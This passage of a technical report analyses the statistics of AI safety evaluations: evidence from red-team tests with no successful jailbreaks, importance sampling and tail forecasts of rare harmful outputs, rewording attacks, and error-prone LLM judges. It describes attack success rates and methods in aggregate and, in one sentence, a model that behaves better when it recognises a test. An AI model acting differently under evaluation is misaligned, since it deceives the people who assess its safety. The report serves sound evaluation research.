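| Elevated rate | Likelihood ratio, no successes | Likelihood ratio, one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| 0.5% | 0.271 | 0.544 |
| 0.1% | 0.771 | 1.542 |
| 0.01% | 0.974 | 1.949 |

If the elevated rate is 1%, a run with no successful attacks cuts the odds of that rate by a factor of nearly 14. If it is 0.1%, someone who began with even odds would still give the elevated rate a 44% chance.

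Kaur also finds the elevated rate at which a clean run and a single success carry equal evidence, ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), or 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above this rate the clean run carries more evidence, and at 1% Kaur puts it at 1.4 times as much. But at 1% both results favour the acceptable rate, because about five successes are expected at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate. A single success counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. At 0.2%, for example, a clean run multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.59 and a single success multiplies them by 1.19, so the two results point in opposite directions and the clean run is the stronger evidence.

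To reach a chosen likelihood ratio τ, a clean test needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)], or roughly −ln τ/(p(1 − r)).

Kaur derives τ from the relative harm of the two possible errors. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily, and the prior odds on the elevated rate are O, the developer should release only when the likelihood ratio is at most τ = 1/(L × O). With even odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01. The next table gives the number of clean attempts that each claim requires.

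| Claim | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has a 95% upper limit | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at the elevated rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
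| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If no attack succeeds in a run of AdvBench, the result can support a conclusion about a tenfold shift in the success rate when the elevated rate is 1%. If that rate is 0.01%, the result supports only an upper limit of 0.57%. Comparing two models is harder. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model, and with 520 prompts per model the probability of detecting it is 22.6%.

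Solving the sample-size formula for the rate gives a boundary of −ln τ/(N(1 − r)), where N is the largest number of attempts a tester's budget allows. For N = 100,000 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below that rate, no test within the budget can even halve the odds, even if no attack succeeds, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. But the budget is a choice, and making it ten times larger would lower the boundary tenfold. Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for its o1 model already covered outputs from 100,000 synthetic prompts. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers can lift a category above the boundary, because the counted event then happens more often.

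### Two rates and independent trials

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on which two rates the tester compares. For 520 clean attempts and an elevated rate of 1%, the odds fall by a factor of 14 if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, by 186 if it is zero, and by only 1.7 if it is 0.9%. The rate labelled acceptable may also be too high. At 0.5%, the risk over 1,000 fresh prompts is 99.3%, so a large shift "towards safety" could still leave at least one harmful answer almost certain. The columns of the table show hypothetical rates. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which column applies, and has to decide which rates would matter in deployment.

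Kaur's formulas also assume independent trials, but positive correlation between trials always makes a result with no successes more likely at a given success rate. In the extreme case where AdvBench's 520 prompts came from 26 templates and each template either always worked or never did, the test would amount to 26 trials. The likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.5% would then rise from 0.073 to 0.88, so the result would be hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

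Kaur acknowledges that the boundary would move if there were a method of eliciting harm whose required effort grew more slowly than 1/p. The formulas extend to attackers who adapt if a whole campaign is treated as one trial. If a campaign succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and against a safe one with probability q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a successful attack to match this, if the success rates per prompt were 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for a safe one. If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, one failed campaign gives 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and even five failures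 in a row lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6. The second attacker also succeeds against most safe models, so each failure is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Five failures in a row would happen only about once in 13,000 times even against a safe model, so seeing them suggests that both assumed rates are wrong.

Success rates alone therefore can't show how strongly a failed attack counts as evidence of safety. To measure q₁, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Even with a control, if nine of ten campaigns against it succeed, the 95% interval for q₁ is still wide, from 55.5% to 99.7%. With q₀ fixed at 0.1, the likelihood ratio of one failed campaign could then range from about a half to less than 1/300. Measuring q₀ is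 harder because it requires a model known to be safe. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also resist more campaigns than the control did, so its failed attacks would be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

### What to publish with a zero

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm. The first entries are the threat, the method of attack, and the trial unit, counts and correlation discussed earlier. The tester then gives an exact upper limit, a second limit that allows for clustering, and the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, which must be fixed in advance. Further entries cover q₁, q₀, the likelihood ratio achieved, and the threshold τ with the costs and prior odds behind it. The tester also reports how well the prompts match real use and how the model handles rephrased requests and unfamiliar attacks.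 The last entries are the strongest claim in the table that the test supports and whether the true rate may lie below the boundary.

For the 300-prompt test, a tester could report 300 trials, no successes, one response per prompt and an upper limit of 0.99%. For an elevated rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.22, and the strongest claim the tester could make is that a model with that rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. For an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.86, and the tester could claim only the upper limit. The tester would also need to do extra work to support the values of q₁ and q₀, or state that they are assumptions.

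Even the basic counts have often been missing. Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator in nine public documents, which cover models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 and Llama 2 to Claude Opus 4. The newer card for Fable 5.1 gives enough detail to recover both counts for its browsing test. When the numerator is zero, only the denominator separates a strong result from a weak one. A published rate of "0.0%" could mean no successes in 50 attempts, with an upper limit of 5.8%, or four successes in 10,000, rounded down, with an upper limit of about 0.09%.

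## Rare outputs and the most dangerous prompt

A prompt that fails in every test attempt may still succeed often enough to matter when attackers keep trying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT set to five open models without jailbreaks. They compared one answer per request, generated without randomness, with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

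| Model | Harmful answer in one attempt | At least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is an ASR@10,000. Some of the increase may come from the automated judge, since it had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 attempts per request, so the ranking also depends on the number of attempts.

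Measuring such small success probabilities directly takes many attempts. For θ = 0.01%, 10,000 attempts give a standard error as large as θ, and reducing it to a tenth of θ takes a million attempts.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Angell and colleagues modify the model to refuse less often, sample answers from this version, and give each harmful answer a weight that reflects how likely the original model was to produce it.

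For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the less safe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate of θ is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over k answers from the less safe version. If that version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a success.

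The proof that this is unbiased is short.

1. The less safe version gives answer x with probability q(x), so a single term averages the sum of q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all the answers it can give.
2. The q(x) cancels, which leaves the sum of p(x)h(x). This is the probability that the original model gives a harmful answer, or θ.
3. An average of k unbiased terms is unbiased.

Step 2 gives the whole of θ only if q(x) is above zero for every harmful answer the original model can give, which is called the support condition. Angell and colleagues require it for all answers, harmful or not, but Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, require it only for the event of interest. If the less safe version can never give some of the harmful answers, the sum leaves them out, and the estimate stays too low however many samples the tester draws.

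Suppose θ is 0.01% and the less safe version answers harmfully 20% of the time, with a weight of 0.0005 for each harmful answer. A sample of 500 answers would contain about 100 harmful ones, giving a standard error of about 9% of θ. If the tester instead made 500 direct attempts, they would see no successes 95% of the time.

The ideal version would give only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal θ, and one sample would be enough. Nobody can sample from this ideal in practice, so Angell and colleagues build a family of modified versions and use 10% of the requests to choose the one closest to it. They can also mix the original model's probabilities into each next-word choice, which guarantees the support condition but does little to limit the weights. With an equal mix, the ratio p/q can reach 2 for each word, so the weight of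 a 100-word answer could in principle reach about 10³⁰.

### Why an unbiased estimate can usually be too low

Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer to a prompt, and the less safe version strongly favours the wrong one.

| Kind of harmful answer | Original model | Less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02% | 50% | 0.0004 |
| Second | 0.08% | 0.01% | 8 |

The true θ is 0.1%. In 95% of runs with 500 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is close to 0.02%, a fifth of the true value. In most of the remaining runs, it appears once and the estimate is about 1.6%. The average over all runs is exactly 0.1%, as the proof shows, but hardly any single run gives an estimate close to that.

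The low runs also look precise. All their weights are equal, so the usual 95% interval is about 0.018% to 0.022%. Choi and Glynn warn that many samples with moderate weights can produce a reassuring sample variance because the sampler hasn't yet reached the most likely part of the event, where the weights are huge. They show that an estimator with too few samples in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the intended one. In this example, the smaller event is the first kind of answer.

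They also find that the required sample size grows exponentially with the relative entropy (a measure of mismatch) between the original distribution restricted to the event and the sampling distribution. A version of the model that answers every request harmfully can therefore be a poor choice for sampling if its harmful answers differ from the original model's.

The problem gets worse if the tester puts the estimate into a nonlinear formula. With θ = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts on this prompt is 63%. The plug-in estimate of this chance is about 18% in most runs and almost 100% in the rest, and averages 22%. So an unbiased estimate of θ leads to a risk estimate that averages about a third of the true risk.

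### The check against direct sampling

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 importance samples per request with the success rates in 10,000 direct attempts. Most estimates agreed well, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. They report that 500 samples can be enough for probabilities of around 0.01%. They also tested two models on 20 questions that invite flattery of the user and 20 that invite invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

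The comparison on harmful requests leaves out every request for which all 10,000 direct attempts failed, which is 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B (see the table above). This exclusion also biases the remaining direct rates upward. A request with θ = 0.001% has a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, and any success makes its measured rate at least 0.01%, which is at least ten times too high. The comparison is therefore good evidence for probabilities well above 0.01% but weak evidence for much smaller ones.

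Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. No feasible number of direct attempts could confirm that figure. It may be right, or it may be too low because the sample missed the answers with large weights. Direct attempts can still reveal a serious underestimate, since a few successes in 10,000 attempts would contradict the figure. If all 10,000 failed, θ would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

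The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts other techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments examine how readable a small story-writing model's text is, not how harmful it is.

### How harmless rewording changes the probability

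Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The estimated θ often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobia, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate the effect, so the researchers took 100 requests and made 100 direct attempts at both the original and the worst rewording of each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A precise θ for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from someone who can rephrase the request, which depends more on the worst wording that person is likely to find.

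### Two opposite errors in the highest success probability

The obvious estimate of the highest θ in deployment is the highest success rate in the test, 80% in the running data. One source of error makes this estimate too high, and another makes it too low.

The highest measured rate tends to overstate its prompt's θ, because a lucky prompt is more likely to rank first. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the highest measured rate is, on average, at least as high as the highest θ in the test. If all 200 prompts had θ = 3.3%, the highest rate from ten attempts each would average 25.6%, nearly eight times the true value. In the running data, the beta distribution fitted earlier by maximum likelihood gives a prompt with eight successes an expected θ of about 64%, compared with the measured 80%. Measuring the top-ranked prompt again with new attempts removes this bias,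 as it does when choosing among attack methods.

However, the highest θ in a small test tends to be lower than the highest θ in deployment, even if the tester knows every θ exactly. Suppose users send M new prompts from the same population as the K test prompts, and no two prompts have the same θ. The most dangerous prompt is equally likely to be any of the K + M, so it is a new one with probability M/(K + M). For 200 test prompts and 100,000 new ones, this probability is 99.8%.

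With 200 prompts and known θs, the tester can use the reasoning behind the rule of three to be 95% confident that no more than 1.5% of the population is worse than the worst prompt in the test. This doesn't limit how much worse those prompts are, and estimating that requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution near its upper end.

### Forecasting the highest probability from the top ten

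Jones and colleagues use such an assumption to forecast the highest θ among n deployment prompts from a test of m prompts. In most of their experiments, they avoid the first error by choosing one harmful sentence per topic and calculating the probability that the model produces it, instead of counting successes. This calculation takes a single pass through the model. The forecast has five steps and uses natural logarithms throughout.

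1. Convert each prompt's θ into a score, −log(−log θ). The score is −2.6 for one in a million, −0.8 for 10% and 0.4 for 50%, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of prompts that exceed the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line by least squares, log(share) = a × score + b, where a is negative.
4. Find the score at which the share is 1/n, which is −(log n + b)/a.
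5. Convert it back into a probability, θ = exp(−exp(−score)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score is approximately linear in that score, far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this type by a loose analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, so the accuracy of this choice has to be tested.

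The line makes −log θ a power law in n. Suppose it puts the top 1 in 100 prompts at θ = 0.001% and the top 1 in 1,000 at 0.01%. In base-10 logarithms, −log θ falls from 5 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.8. The next two values are 3.2 and 2.56, which give a θ of 0.06% for 1 in 10,000 and 0.28% for 1 in 100,000. If θ at 1 in 1,000 were 0.02% instead, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.95%, more than three times as high.

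For the running data, the same procedure forecasts a highest θ of 90% among 200 prompts and 98.7% among 1,000. These forecasts are not very reliable because, with ten attempts per prompt, the top ten scores take only three distinct values, and the highest score is probably an overestimate. A prompt that succeeded in all ten attempts would have an infinite score. A developer who has already found prompts that work most of the time has little need for the forecast. It is more useful when every θ in the test is low.

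### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest θ among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The method fits a line to the top ten scores, while the baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −log θ is log-normal. The first three rows give the average error in powers of ten.

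| Measure | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest θ | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Fresh-prompt risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Forecasts of the highest θ that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The absolute errors were below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the extreme-value method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with only 0.08 for the baseline.

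For a safety forecast, being too low in 34% of cases is much better than in 72%. Jones and colleagues consider both methods biased because an unbiased one would be too low half the time. This report uses "unbiased" in a different sense, in which the importance-sampling example was unbiased even though it was too low in 95% of runs. But the share of forecasts that are too low is invariant, meaning it is the same for θ, the score and any risk that rises with θ.

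The method also did fairly well when Jones and colleagues estimated θ for Claude 3.5 Haiku by repeated sampling, with 100 or 500 answers per prompt. The forecast was above 50% in 75% of the cases where no test prompt had a measured rate above 50% but at least one deployment prompt did. In a further experiment, on the probability that a model chooses a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question, 24% of the forecasts were too low.

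### What can go wrong with ten points

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error in this forecast into random noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of prompt that the test missed.

Even when the tail is straight, a forecast fitted to ten points is too high on average. One cause is Jensen's inequality. The true share of prompts above the top test score averages 1/(m + 1), but the line uses the logarithm of the share, whose average is lower than log(1/(m + 1)). The top scores therefore lie deeper in the tail than the fit assumes, and the line is too steep. When deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many prompts as deployment has. This may help explain why fewer than half of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections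 that remove this bias exactly for a given number of points, but the forecasts still scatter considerably.

Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low, but missing an unusually effective kind of prompt makes it too low. If one prompt in 10,000 is of such a kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. When the test contains none, its top ten scores describe only ordinary prompts. No forecasting method can correct for this if the scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

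Schwarzer and Niekum found forecasts that were too low in data from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They calculated the probability that a model's reply to a prompt marked as toxic begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, each of the eleven models had some deployment sizes at which the forecast was too low. At the worst size for each model, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This test was very small, but a larger one did not simply remove the error. On a closely related score, with deployment ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 and 25,000.

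They propose fine-tuning the model until its tail follows the line, instead of changing the forecaster. In a game where prompts are meant to extract a password from a small model, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60.

The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on prompts from different distributions, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with data from live use. Their tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test,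 so a forecast for billions of prompts from a test of 1,000 would go far beyond what they checked.

### Combining the two methods

Importance sampling could give the forecast better inputs than the probability of one chosen sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues suggest this, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same use for its own estimation method. But selecting the top ten estimates brings back the first error. If 1,000 prompts all resembled the example with two kinds of harmful answer, about 49 of them would have an estimate of 1.6% or more, although every true θ is 0.1%. All ten estimates used in the fit would come from this group. The tester would need to estimate θ again for the top prompts with new samples before fitting the line.

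Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast that doesn't extrapolate the tail. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. If a share F of the test prompts has an estimated θ below some threshold, the forecast chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts matched the simulated deployment well, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the deployment prompts were unusually similar to the test prompts. For any threshold above the highest estimate in the test set, F is 1, so the forecast risk is zero.

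A tester can also search for rare prompts while tracking how rare they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied importance sampling to the prompts of small models and found that it tended to beat extrapolation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only the model's answers. The tester generates random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most severe responses, generates variants whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions. If the tester keeps 10% in each of three rounds and 20% of the last batch crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

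Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Their method requires a graded measure of severity, which a count of successes doesn't provide. The prompts are also strings generated from random numbers using a second model's vocabulary, so they caution that the results are reference values for comparing models, not estimates of how often such answers occur in deployment.

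*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach, which instead takes real past conversations and has a new model write the next response. This makes the prompts realistic, but Eshra and colleagues point out that the estimates lose precision when the behaviour is very rare.

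## Judge errors and test prompts unlike real use

The estimates so far assume that the judge labels every response correctly and that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts in real use. If either assumption is false, a larger test narrows the interval without removing the bias.

### What an imperfect judge measures

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes. An attempt really succeeds with probability μ and fails with probability 1 − μ, so

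Expected measured rate = TPR × μ + FPR × (1 − μ).

When the true rate μ is low, nearly every attempt fails, so the judge's false positives can outnumber its true positives. If the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, a model with a true rate of 1.5% has an expected measured rate of 3.3%, and 2.0 points of that are false positives. Testing 20,000 prompts instead of 200 would measure the 3.3% more precisely but would not remove the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured rate is too high on average whenever the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 16.7% for this judge.

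Solving the equation for μ gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

Corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge's TPR is 90%, the 3.3% attack success rate measured in the running example corrects to 1.5% with an FPR of 2%, and to 0.3% with an FPR of 3%. The risk over 50 fresh prompts falls from 81.3% to 52.5% with the lower FPR and to 15.9% with the higher one, so a one-point difference in FPR matters more here than the choice of interval.

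If the tester knows both error rates exactly, the corrected rate is linear in the measured rate and therefore unbiased. Usually the tester has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have also labelled. These estimates appear in the denominator of the correction, so the corrected rate is no longer exactly unbiased.

### How a small labelled sample upsets the correction

Suppose people have labelled 100 harmless responses, the judge's true FPR is 2%, and its TPR is known to be 90%. The number of false positives among the 100 varies by chance, and the corrected rate varies with it.

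| False positives among 100 harmless responses | Chance | Corrected rate for the running data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 or more | 14.1% | −0.8% or lower |

One sample in seven gives an impossible negative rate. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

Variance = [V + (1 − μ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + μ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

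Here V is the variance of the measured rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful responses. With the running test's standard error of 0.81 points, 100 harmless responses and 50 harmful ones, the corrected 1.5% has a standard error of 1.8 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the FPR. The tester would need about 290 labelled harmless responses to reduce that part to the size of V. Uncertainty about the TPR adds little at such low rates because the formula multiplies its term by μ², so most of the labelling effort should go to harmless responses.

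The correction can make the estimate worse. With only 50 harmless responses, the corrected estimate in this example has a root mean squared error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the uncorrected estimate of 3.3%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces this warning to epidemiology and adds that the variance grows as 1/(TPR − FPR)², so the correction is very unstable when the judge barely separates successes from failures.

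Published evaluations have had this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether AI recommenders suggest items that exist in a catalogue, had only three labels for estimating one of the judge's error rates on a film data set. Three of the four corrected rates for that data set were below zero.

The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which the judge reported no failures but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative regardless of the judge's error rates. We can still calculate an upper limit on μ. The measured rate is on average at least TPR × μ, so the limit is the usual one divided by the TPR. For 300 attempts with no recorded success, the limit is 1.1% with a TPR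 of 90% and 5.0% with a TPR of 20%.

Another correction, prediction-powered inference, needs neither error rate. People label a random sample of the test responses, and the tester adds the judge's success rate on the whole test to the people's rate on the sample, then subtracts the judge's rate on the sample. If people find 2% in the sample while the judge finds 4% there and 3.3% overall, the estimate is 1.3%. The estimate is unbiased because the judge's rate on a random sample equals, on average, its rate on the whole test. In Fiedler's simulations, the confidence intervals from a refined version had close to their stated coverage even with poor judges.

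Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the labelled responses come from a different distribution than the test responses, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works. But the correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and the evidence below suggests that they often don't. Labelling fresh responses from every model tested avoids both problems, but a small sample may contain few real successes. With a true rate of 1.5%, a sample of 200 would contain about three.

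### False positives under repetition

Each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a model never fails and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of a false positive, the judge marks all 100 attempts on a prompt correctly with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the measured ASR@100 is 63.4% when the true value is 0. If the judge instead misread every response to the same 1% of prompts, the measured ASR@100 would be 1%. The average false positive rate is 1% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to correct ASR@N.

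The running data help show which case applies. If the judge had an FPR of 3% and its mistakes were independent, only 74% of prompts would have no recorded successes in ten attempts, even for a model that resisted every attack. In the test, 85% of prompts had none. An FPR as high as 3% would therefore fit these counts only if the mistakes clustered on certain prompts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition with three judges in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to a Llama 2 7B model. With one response per request, no judge recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a keyword check, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a Qwen3 model with a written scoring guide. An informal manual review found a share of about 42%.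 The keyword check counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the text is incoherent. If the manual review is roughly right, repetition exposed many real failures, but the keyword check reported more than twice as many as there were.

However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false positives often affected results from repeated sampling less than single-attempt results, because most runs contained several responses flagged as harmful and only one had to be genuine. If each flagged response independently had a 22% chance of being genuine, ten flagged responses to a prompt would include at least one genuine success 92% of the time. The prompts most in doubt are those with a single flagged response, which make up 18 of the 30 that count towards ASR@10 in the running data.

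### Judges that err differently by model and attack

A judge with constant error rates would rank systems correctly on average, provided its TPR exceeded its FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this can fail when the rates differ between systems. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a characteristic safe response of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

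Correcting one model's measured rate with the judge's error rates on another model can widen a false gap between them. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 1.5% and the judge's TPR is 90% on both, but its FPR is 2% on model A and 3% on model B. The measured rates average 3.3% and 4.3%. Correcting both with model A's error rates gives 1.5% and 2.6%, so model B looks 1.7 times as risky as model A, up from 1.3 times before correction. Fiedler found a worse case on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, and a comparison using shared error rates favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

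The gap between judges can vary greatly from one attack to another. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attack methods on three models. For attacks in low-resource languages, the keyword check found 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) and the Qwen3 judge found four (2.7%). These attacks ranked first of the eight by the keyword check and last by the Qwen3 judge. Of 50 responses to them reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. No judge was the strictest for every attack. For another method, the Qwen3 judge found 56 successes in 150 cases and the trained classifier found none.

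*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on responses from four open models under five attack methods. Of 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, people rated only 1,437 harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Many of their accuracy scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a larger Gemma model. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

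These accuracies probably understate how accurate the judges are over a whole test. The first judge had already marked every labelled response as harmful, so the sample lacked the refusals that are easy to classify. The design also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. Precision depends on the true success rate, μ, as well as on the judge. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, precision is about 40% when μ is 1.5% and 92% when μ is 20%. Precision measured on one model or attack therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if the judge's error rates do.

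Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, examined Garak, a widely used open-source program that attacks a model automatically and reports success rates. They ran 25 categories of attack three times against each of three models, which gave about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Garak's own judges, which mostly look for fixed words and patterns, and the language model Grok-4.1 each marked every response. They disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

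A third judge, GPT-5.2, supplied reference labels for the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judges matched these labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time, though Garak's judges did better in four categories. Replacing all of Garak's judges with Grok-4.1 was slightly less accurate than replacing only 17. The researchers estimated that judge errors could shift a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They calculated these ranges by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and the reference disagreed. This method allows for all the errors being in the same direction, so the ranges are closer to worst cases than to confidence intervals.

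The reference labels also contain errors. GPT-5.2 was 93% accurate on 200 responses that one of the researchers labelled by hand, with ten false positives and four false negatives. Such errors could explain much of its 11% disagreement with Grok-4.1, but they are unlikely to explain disagreements of 50% or more between the original judges.

### A clean test on the wrong prompts

Even a perfect judge can't correct for test prompts that differ from those in use. Suppose one kind of request always succeeds and makes up 0.1% of the population from which the tester draws, but 20% of hostile use. A test of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none of these requests. The test would then support an upper limit of 1% on a deployment rate that is at least 20%.

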